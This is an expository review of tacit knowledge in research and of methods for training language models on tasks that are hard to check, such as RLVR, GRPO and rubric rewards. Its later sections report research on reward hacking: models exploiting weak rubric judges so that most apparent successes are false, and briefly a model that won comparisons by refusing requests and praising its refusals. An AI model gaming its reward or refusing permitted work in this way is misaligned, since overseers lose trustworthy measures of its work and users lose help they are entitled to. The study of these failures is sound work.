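Research tasks also vary in how well they let people develop reliable judgement. Debugging a program or adjusting a familiar instrument gives quick, clear feedback many times a day, so a practised researcher's hunch about a fault deserves some trust. Predicting the result of a short experiment is harder, but researchers can write down their forecasts and score them within weeks. Good judgement is difficult to develop in choosing research problems, because a researcher makes few such choices and the feedback on them is slow and incomplete.

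Experience does not guarantee good intuition, even for routine choices. Psychologists asked expert methodologists and statisticians, including two textbook authors, how many participants various experiments needed. The experts' intuitive answers were poor, even though they knew rules that would have given better ones. An explicit calculation should therefore replace intuition in choosing sample sizes.

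### Deciding whether to abandon an experiment

Suppose a team is testing whether a new drug slows the growth of cancer cells in a dish. Four runs have shown no effect, and another would take three weeks. The team can split the decision into five questions:

| Question | How the team can answer it | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Would a run have detected a real effect? | Calculate from the number of dishes and the normal variation in growth | How large an effect to expect |
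| Is the set-up working? | Test a drug known to slow these cells | Faults that affect only the new drug, such as decay in storage |
| How likely did an effect seem at the start? | Count how often similar drugs have worked | Which drugs are similar enough to count |
| What would continuing cost? | Add up the time and materials | Whether the work will take longer than planned |
| What else could the team do? | List other projects and their costs | What each project would be worth if it succeeded |

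Suppose the drug seemed 50% likely to work before the runs, a sound run has a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, and no run shows an effect that isn't there. If the drug works, the chance of four failures in a row is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%. If it does not work, four failures are certain. After four failures, the probability that the drug works is therefore 0.0256/1.0256, or about 2.5%, and the team should probably stop.

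But the runs may share a hidden fault that would conceal any effect. Let f be the probability of such a fault. If the drug works, the chance of four failures is now f + (1 − f) × 0.0256.

| Probability of a hidden fault before the runs | Probability that the drug works after four failures | Probability that a fifth identical run shows an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 11% | 1.2% |
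| 30% | 24% | 0.8% |

Making the pieces explicit has already helped by showing that repeating the same run is a poor idea in every row. The team should either abandon the project or look for a fault. The better choice depends heavily on f, which none of the calculations supplies. A technician who has often tracked down faults in this kind of test, and seen whether fixing them worked, may have a good sense of f, while a newcomer's estimate could be little more than a guess.

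The team also has to know where to look. Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem", in which team members imagine, before a project starts, that it has failed, and each write down reasons why. This can bring out worries that people have kept to themselves, but it would not have helped the TEA laser builders, since none of them suspected that the length of the wire mattered.

A formula for deciding when to abandon an experiment might do better than the team's judgement, as Meehl's and Dawes's evidence suggests. To fit its weights, someone would need records of many similar experiments and a reliable measure of success. Abandoned experiments have no final result, so the records would not show which would have worked. A laboratory could find out by continuing a few unpromising experiments chosen at random, but at three weeks a run this would take a lot of laboratory time.

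The list of questions can also be too narrow. The treated cells might grow at the normal rate but change shape, which could be more interesting than what the team was looking for. A researcher looking at the dishes might notice the change, but a worker who received only the growth figures would have no reason to ask about it.

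## Can models learn tacit knowledge from text and examples?

Splitting a judgement into explicit pieces works only if someone can name them. A language model may not need anyone to name them, because it learns from examples of what people have written and done. How much of an expert's tacit knowledge it can pick up depends on what those examples contain.

### What experts tell each other

Harry Collins, who studied the TEA laser, has argued with the computer scientist Simon Thorne that the examples leave out something essential. Collins and Thorne reason as follows:

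1. Scientists have far too much to read, so they must decide what to ignore.
2. They decide mostly by tacit knowledge, which they acquire by talking with other specialists in small, closed groups.
3. Language models learn from written text and take no part in those conversations.
4. Models therefore lack this judgement, except where scientists have already written their verdicts down.

Their main example is the paper that attacked the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors and that specialists declined to pursue. Collins listed eight reasons for the refusal, seven of which came from physicists. The journal and author were unfamiliar, and the style was odd. The author had achieved little in science, and the physicists knew of no similar article by the author. The journal and the paper relied on a small circle of people who cited one another, and the paper looked like a typical attack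 on relativity, a cause that mainstream physicists gave up on long ago. Collins added that a physicist's training directs attention to some journals and assumptions and away from others.

A program could look up several of these things, such as the author's publications and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne agree that it could check citations but ask what the cut-off would be, since their own paper cites Collins so often that it might fail the test. They also allow that a model might learn similar criteria from text alone. But they object that a rule based on how often an idea appears in the literature would reject every radical idea. Physicists, however, sometimes consider strange claims, as they did when Joseph Weber announced that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

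But a model doesn't have to judge an idea by how common it is, and it could have learned of Weber's standing from the written record. Collins and Thorne don't report testing whether a model would set the fringe paper aside. Their example shows how physicists made the decision, but a model may be able to reach the same decision in another way.

The argument is more convincing about timing. Some builders of the TEA laser copied the raised capacitor from a working machine before anyone had explained why it mattered. The explanation is now in print, so a model can learn it. But Collins and Thorne point out that new unwritten know-how keeps appearing as the old reaches print, so a model that learns only from text will always be somewhat behind the specialists. The delay matters little in a settled field, but it could matter a great deal in choosing the next experiment, when it may be most useful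 to know which recent result nobody in the field trusts.

Collins and Thorne think this gap may not be permanent. Models can now handle speech, so one could in principle listen to a group of specialists, as Collins did for 45 years with gravitational-wave physicists. Collins and Thorne expect that the model, like Collins, would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. They also warn against training models on recorded speech in general, because nobody would control who contributed, whereas expert groups control who takes part in their discussions. A laboratory could avoid much of that problem by recording only its own meetings, if its members agreed to be recorded.

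### Cars, goats and unfamiliar questions

Collins and Thorne did test models on a different kind of judgement. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In April 2025 they gave 20 models the problem, changing only the players, who became survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten human answers they counted did consider it.

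The researchers had discarded four other human answers, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. Even if all four had missed the point, the contrast would be large, at ten out of 14 against none out of 20. However, the people had an advantage because the researchers had just explained the ordinary version to them, which would have made the apocalypse stand out as the change.

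The test shows that models of that time could let a famous puzzle override an unusual detail. It is weak evidence about conversation among experts, because anyone can read that goats give milk and that cars need petrol. Collins and Thorne blame the lack of written discussion of this variant, and they expected models to solve it once their paper had circulated. They had seen this happen with a version in which the boxes had glass doors, which ChatGPT failed in 2023 and later solved. But Collins then made up another version, in which the goats defecate on the way to their boxes, and ChatGPT handled that perfectly too. Collins and Thorne admit they do not know how, and their theory does not easily explain it.

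*Mean Articulation Machines* raises a related worry, that models favour whatever appears most often in their training text. It cites tests that McCoy and colleagues published in 2023. Models could decode a message in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher that is popular online, but failed when the shift was two or eight places. They recalled 99% of very famous people's birthdays and about 23% of obscure people's. If rare knowledge is hard for a model to learn, the know-how of a few specialists should be especially hard.

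Those tests used older models. Newer ones depend much less on familiar wording, as shown by Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on planning problems with disguised names. But some of what specialists know is like an obscure birthday, which a model can't work out by reasoning.

### Learning a skill that nobody has stated

For most of the history of computing, a programmer had to understand a task well enough to write instructions for it. Many tasks resisted automation because people could perform them but not explain how. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) cite the economist David Autor on the paradox and argue that machine learning may overcome it by inferring what to do from examples. A network can learn to recognise faces, one of Polanyi's examples, without anyone listing the features that distinguish them. A language model asked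 to refuse an employee a raise will write a professional note, although no programmer has told it what tone to take.

This reply undermines any argument that models cannot learn a skill simply because nobody has put it into words. Models still need enough examples that show the skill.

Some philosophers doubt that what a network learns this way deserves to be called knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies was looking for something between two extremes. A program knows a rule explicitly if the rule is in its code or database. It merely conforms to a rule if its answers happen to match. For example, a program that separates pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, and its answers would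 not reveal which one it used, if either. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written anywhere inside it but some internal structure corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour. Davies set three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that belong together in meaning must go through a shared mechanism. For instance, one mechanism should handle every question that depends on the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. A system that had memorised a separate answer to each question would fail this condition, even if all its answers were right.
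- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs must also share some physical property that sets the mechanism going.

Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition. The word "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no identical property. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding replies that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

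The evidence for a shared mechanism comes from a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed a small part of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model then also gave the new location in response to paraphrases, while most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, the change would have affected only one of them.

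Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some changed unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the original method may not reliably find where a model stores a fact.

Davies's definition also differs from Polanyi's. In Davies's sense, the knowledge is tacit because nobody can read it off the network. People can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so the experiment does not show that a model has learned something people cannot say. Budding answers the objection that a program trained to predict words can only memorise them. To find out whether a model has absorbed an expert's unstated skill, someone has to see how well it does the expert's work, or helps others do it.

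### An assistant trained on skilled conversations

The best evidence that a model can pass on unstated skill comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large business-software company. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The best agents tended to ask more questions before suggesting a solution. They also knew how to calm an angry customer, which is hard to write down as a rule.

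A supplier fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on past chats. Each chat had labels showing, for example, whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The resulting assistant suggested replies in real time, and agents could use, edit or ignore them.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%, and those with two months' experience did as well as unaided agents with more than six. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. These results are consistent with the assistant mainly passing on what the best agents already did.

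Some of the gain probably came from typing less, but agents also seem to have learned from the assistant's suggestions. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, so the researchers compared each agent's change in performance with that of agents who did not yet have it. A small pilot, in which the company gave the assistant to about half of some 50 agents at random, had similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba, where support agents with an AI assistant finished chats faster and received higher ratings from customers. Ratings again rose most for the weaker agents.

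Customer support skill is partly tacit, but it is a favourable case because the company can tell soon after a chat whether the agent solved the problem, and because there are many examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on three million chats. The AI assistant they studied helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which still appeared often enough in the training data. It made no suggestions for problems with too little data, and a researcher's most important decisions are often problems of this kind.

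Top agents followed the assistant's suggestions more over time, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if these agents contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the assistant may have less to learn from when new problems appear.

Companies are now trying this with other kinds of work. *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) describes pilot projects at leading Japanese firms, which have long considered the unwritten knowledge in their workplaces a competitive advantage.

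### What the records leave out

Before the support company introduced the assistant, its agents resolved about 82% of chats. The company kept records of the unresolved chats too, so a model could compare the two groups and learn what made the difference. Published science contains far fewer failures, because a laboratory whose experiment never worked usually has little to publish.

Suppose that laboratories can carry out a delicate step by method A or method B, and that they publish only when it works:

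| Method | Attempts | Successes, all published | Failures, none published | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| B | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Method B works three times as often as method A, but 77% of the published reports describe A. A model trained on those reports could reasonably infer that A was the standard method, but could not learn that it usually fails. More reports in the same proportions would not help. Specialists might know about the failures, because people who have wasted months on method A tend to tell their colleagues. This is perhaps the best reason to take Collins and Thorne's point about conversation seriously.

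Laboratory notebooks contain some of the missing failures, and a model could learn from them if their owners shared them. But a notebook includes only what its author thought worth writing down. A builder whose TEA laser would not fire in 1971 might have noted the voltage, the gas mixture and the shape of the electrodes, but not the position of the capacitor. Photographs of working and failed lasers would have shown the difference in position even though nobody knew it mattered, so pictures and video may preserve tacit knowledge that text does not.

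Even complete notebooks would not show how rejected projects would have turned out, so a model could not learn from them which rejections were mistakes.

### Experienced programmers and their own code

If an assistant mostly passes on what skilled people already know, it should help novices more than experts, and it may even hinder experts. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, tested AI tools with experienced open-source developers. The developers chose real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

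The first trial ran from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best, and they reported that the AI did not use important tacit knowledge or context. The code itself was public, so the tools probably lacked knowledge that nobody had recorded in it, such as why the team had rejected an obvious design. The slowdown could also have other causes. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and may have used it too often because they overestimated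 it. The trial was not designed to separate these causes.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) gives the results:

| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | Ten from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
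| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

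METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up, but believes AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools. A lack of tacit knowledge did not prevent the tools from improving, but the later trial does not show whether they became better at working out a project's unwritten conventions or simply made fewer mistakes.

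### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work requires manual and visual skill as well as knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them five biology tasks over eight weeks. Each person worked alone, with no training beyond safety and a four-hour introduction to language models. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of the time, while the rest could use only the internet. The assessors did not know which group each person was in.

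The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The models did seem to help people get further. At 21 of the 22 stages tracked, a larger share of the group with models got through. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, about six days sooner than the other group, of whom 55.3% succeeded. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial's planners had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people completed the core tasks that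 the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

More than half of the novices who had only the internet managed to grow cells. The researchers had expected this to be hard for them, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. It depends on tacit skills such as keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The novices could try as often as they liked and, as with the TEA laser, could tell whether they had succeeded, because a machine measured how many of their cells were alive.

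Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey this sort of skill better than text. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials in a task that required choosing the right ones. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were right about as often as the other group. A novice may not know enough to spot a bad suggestion, whereas the support agents could usually judge whether a suggested reply made sense.

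Participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. The trial took place in mid-2025, and its results may not hold for newer models or for users with more practice.

### Adapting a protocol as an expert would

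Trained scientists rarely follow a published protocol exactly. They change it to suit their samples, equipment and aims, and each change may affect later steps. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 tasks based on the differences between published protocols and versions that scientists had modified on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work. In each task, a model receives the original protocol and a scientist's question, and another model grades its answer against a list of weighted criteria. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each task.

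This is a good way to get at knowledge that manuals omit, because it starts from what scientists did rather than what they say they do. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, earned 59.2% of the available points, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse when a task required an expert's sense of the most likely explanation or best approach, which may be why they were weaker at troubleshooting and adapting procedures.

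That pattern fits the idea that models lack some tacit knowledge, but Sivakumar and colleagues identified it by reading the failures informally. They did not measure how human experts would score, and experts might also disagree about the best approach. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and models could not ask the scientist any questions before answering. Scores also depended on the grader. On a sample of 20 tasks, using Claude Opus 5 as the grader raised the average score across all the models by about six points and Opus 5's own score by about 11.

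The models could often produce a better answer than their first. Claude Opus 5's score would rise to 75.3% if someone could always pick the best of ten attempts. The test has criteria for identifying the best attempt, but a scientist at the bench would have to recognise it without them, which takes much the same expertise that the models seem to lack.

The criteria come from the change a scientist made, and the records may omit other changes the scientist tried first and abandoned. Nobody ran the models' versions in a laboratory. A suggestion that differs from the scientist's could therefore lose points even if it would have worked better.

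## Can training work where answers cannot be checked?

Records of expert work leave out most failures, but a model can also learn by practising, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a way to tell success from failure. Where a task has no reliable check, researchers are trying several substitutes for one.

### How does practice with a check work?

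Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check of the answer as the reward. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and compares it with the known one. In the definition in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
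3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that every token in an answer shares the same advantage. A faulty step in a right answer is therefore reinforced as much as a clever one, and only training on many questions can separate them.

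If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When each answer is right with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

Larger groups help but require more computation. At a 1% success rate, the model learns nothing from 53% of groups, even with 64 attempts in each. It must therefore already succeed occasionally for this training to improve it.

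The check also has to be reliable. Suppose one of eight answers is right, but three wrong ones also pass because the check is faulty. All four have the same advantage, so training makes the model more likely to give the three wrong answers as well as the right one. A faulty checker that screens finished plans lets some bad ones through, and using it in training also teaches the model to produce more of them.

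### Does ease of checking predict what AI will master?

Jason Wei's claim that checkable tasks are easier to train for, which Wei calls "verifier's law", includes a prediction that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
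- The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

A model can practice a task with these properties many times and learn from each attempt. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a given size. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), also thinks the best predictor of whether AI can learn a task is whether the results can be checked. He adds that the learner must be able to start again after each attempt.

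Choosing a research problem has almost none of these properties. Wei notes that many scientific hypotheses take longer to test than to propose. Suggesting a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A laboratory also can't start over after a failed project and try another with the same money and staff time.

As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Few popular benchmarks therefore cover tasks that are hard to check, so the record of solved benchmarks provides little evidence about those tasks. Models learned to write fluent prose by predicting text, without anyone checking its quality. Wei's claim is more convincing about what models can learn by practice than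 about everything they can learn.

### Does this training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so it may only make those successes more frequent. Yue and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RLVR-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up when given enough attempts.

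*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view. It cites experiments with artificial tasks, such as the Countdown number puzzle, in which training substantially raised pass@k. It argues that training improves simple steps the model can already do, which the model then combines into solutions it did not produce before. For example, if a solution needs five steps that each succeed 40% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 1% of the time. Raising each step to 90% raises the whole to 59%. The dispute is partly about words, because one could describe this as either sharpening five old skills or gaining a new one.

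Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the decisions that training changes. They compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by RLVR on 120 competition maths problems. Training had raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

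Simpler changes helped much less. A method that favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability brought no gain on these problems. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

The 4% figure understates the change, since each inserted token affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The answers became nearly twice as long. Even so, the base model could evidently write most of each solution itself once it had help with a few choices. Training also seems to have made the model's answers less varied. With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested only models with up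 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger ones.

These choices resemble a tacit skill. The researchers could locate them but could not reproduce them with the simple rules they tried. The model had learned them from checks on final answers, without anyone explaining which choices were good.

### Rewards from a written list of criteria

When there is no known answer to compare a response with, training can use a rubric instead. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as an organised set of criteria in plain language. Each criterion should be independent of the others, and different judges should be able to reach the same verdict on it. During training, a model judge usually decides whether a response meets each criterion.

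Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give positive weights to desirable qualities and negative weights to faults. Their reward is

(weights of the qualities present + sizes of the weights of the faults avoided) / (sizes of all the weights added together).

Consider a response that advises the team whose cancer drug has shown no effect in four runs:

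| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests testing a drug known to slow these cells | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Calculates whether a run would have detected a real effect | 2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a fifth identical run | −1 | No | 1 |

The reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. Some researchers instead subtract points for faults and divide by the positive weights alone, which gives 3/5 here. GRPO training has the same effect with either score, because for any one question the two differ only in scale and offset, and step 3 removes both differences.

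A response gets no reward for a quality that is not on the list used to score it. If a response points out that the treated cells have changed shape, and the list does not cover this, its reward is the same as without that remark, even if the change matters more than anything on the list. When response length is limited, training favours replacing the remark with something that raises the score.

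Rubrics reduce the shortage of successes, because eight unsatisfactory answers usually get different scores. Bansal and colleagues used this when training a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, tested the resulting scores against other expert grades, and then combined the rubric with an automatic measure of the search results. A pass-or-fail reward distinguished between answers in only 6.5% of groups, while the combined reward did so in 44%. The searches improved by up to about 6%.

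The method draws out expertise through discussion of particular cases, much as researchers did with the nurses who could recognise infections. However, Bansal and colleagues trained and tested their model on general questions with known answers. Their results show that expert criteria can make practice more productive, but do not show how well the method works when no answer key exists.

### Can a model judge its own work?

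Writing a good story may be harder than recognising one. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had each of two small Qwen3 models write several stories per prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, tended to prefer the chosen stories to single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from, and the larger Qwen3 model chose better. A model's judgement can therefore contain some information that its writing does not yet reflect.

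Turning that judgement into a reward is harder. When Motwani and colleagues trained with a fixed rubric, the reward rose steadily but the stories did not consistently improve. They then had the judge compare answers in pairs, and set each answer's reward on each criterion to the share of other answers it beat. They also introduced a new criterion every 100 training steps and gave it half of the total weight, which changed the target before the model could exploit any one criterion too heavily.

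The 4-billion-parameter model then continued to improve for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. It also improved by 14.6% on health questions. These gains are real, but writing better stories than the original small model is still far from writing like an expert. Someone also had to write the criteria. The method delays the point at which a model starts to exploit a rubric, but it doesn't supply what the rubric omits.

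### Learning from experts' finished work

A model can also learn by imitating expert demonstrations. This requires no checker during training, but demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning are hard to obtain because most finished work shows only the result.

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the company StepFun, describes an attempt to reconstruct the missing plans. StepFun's system searches for information, compares sources and writes reports. The team made planning examples from technical reports, academic surveys and financial analyses. It removed the experimental details and results, then had a language model infer the task and plan that could have produced each document. Agents carried out the tasks, and the team discarded runs that departed significantly from the reconstructed plan.

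Each plan is likely to be feasible, since it comes from a report of completed work. But the planner has access to the outcome. The builder of a working TEA laser might report that the capacitor should be raised close to the electrode, and the reconstructed plan would include that step from the start. It would not show how to proceed when nobody yet knows why the laser fails to fire. Discarding runs that depart from the plan may also remove better ways of doing the task.

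The team used other methods to include some experience of failure. When a model got a search question with a known answer wrong, it reflected on the error and tried again, up to three times. The team also kept some runs in which a tool failed and the model recovered. After this training on examples, the model practised on whole research tasks, with rewards based on a rubric.

Step-DeepResearch, a 32-billion-parameter system, scored 61.4 on ResearchRubrics, a test that marks reports against expert criteria. Google's Gemini DeepResearch scored 63.7. Step-DeepResearch did much worse on philosophy (46.1) than on science and engineering (64.7). It is unclear how much the reconstructed plans contributed. Human evaluators compared the full system with a version that skipped the intermediate stage of training, which included planning data. The full system won 30 of the 70 comparisons and lost 21.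 Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the skipped stage included much else besides plans.

An earlier version scored 57 on ResearchRubrics, but human evaluators found that it tended to collect fragments of information instead of analysing them. The team concluded that the checklist gave more credit for including key points than for connecting them. It retrained the model on more connected prose and used pairwise comparisons to select better reports. The team also had models write rubrics from exemplary reports, but the resulting scores differed from human opinion, and people had to rewrite the rubrics substantially to make them usable.

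### How badly do rubric rewards go wrong?

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to stand for. The model that learned to win writing comparisons by refusing requests and praising its refusals is an extreme example. Mahmoud and colleagues measured more ordinary cases by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A weak model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, judged them in others. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same responses with the same rubrics.

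Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three stronger judges rejected it.

| Training judge and subject | Wrong share of newly met criteria |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
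| Strong judge, science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the apparent new successes were false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores given by the weak judge kept rising. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the judge in the same way.

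The judges made three main types of mistake. In 36% of cases, a criterion required several things and the judge accepted only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had not stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. The strong judge made about one seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect some of this exploitation without stronger judges. They measured how likely the model was to write rubric-guided answers when it could not see the rubric. This measure stopped improving around the same time as the stronger judges' scores, so it can indicate when to stop training. But both measures use the same rubric, so neither is designed to reveal what it leaves out.

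That omission caused a separate problem, even with the strong judge. With the rubric, the three leading models judged the trained model better on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without it, they judged the original model better overall on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The content of the rubrics plausibly explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric's author can list facts that an answer should mention, but can't list every way it might mislead. As training continued, responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would prevent this. The judges of overall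 quality were also language models, though their verdicts on individual criteria agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with each other.

### Does it matter whether a judge's errors are random?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions with 12 different judges. The judge that agreed most with leading models was not always the best one for training. On a mixed set of medical questions, training with a judge that had relatively high agreement raised the score from 0.33 to 0.37, while training with one that had lower agreement raised it to 0.46.

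Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each test, and its grading cost about 99% less than the leading models'. Plesner and colleagues picked this judge after seeing the results, so choosing a judge would be harder for a new user. Training with the weakest judge cut the smallest model's score on the mixed medical questions from 0.29 to 0.03 and shortened its answers to about one token. Another judge had fairly good agreement but still produced very poor models.

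Random errors are relatively harmless in principle. Suppose a check gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the answer. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − e and a wrong one earns e, a difference of 1 − 2e. An error rate of 20% reduces that difference from 1 to 0.6, but the right answer still earns more. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which random errors of up to 20% in programming tests lowered performance by only about one point.

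Systematic errors do not average out. If a judge gives credit whenever a response mentions the right topic, a vague mention always scores as high as a correct claim. When the vague mention is easier to write, training will favour it. The recurring mistakes Mahmoud and colleagues found are largely of this kind.

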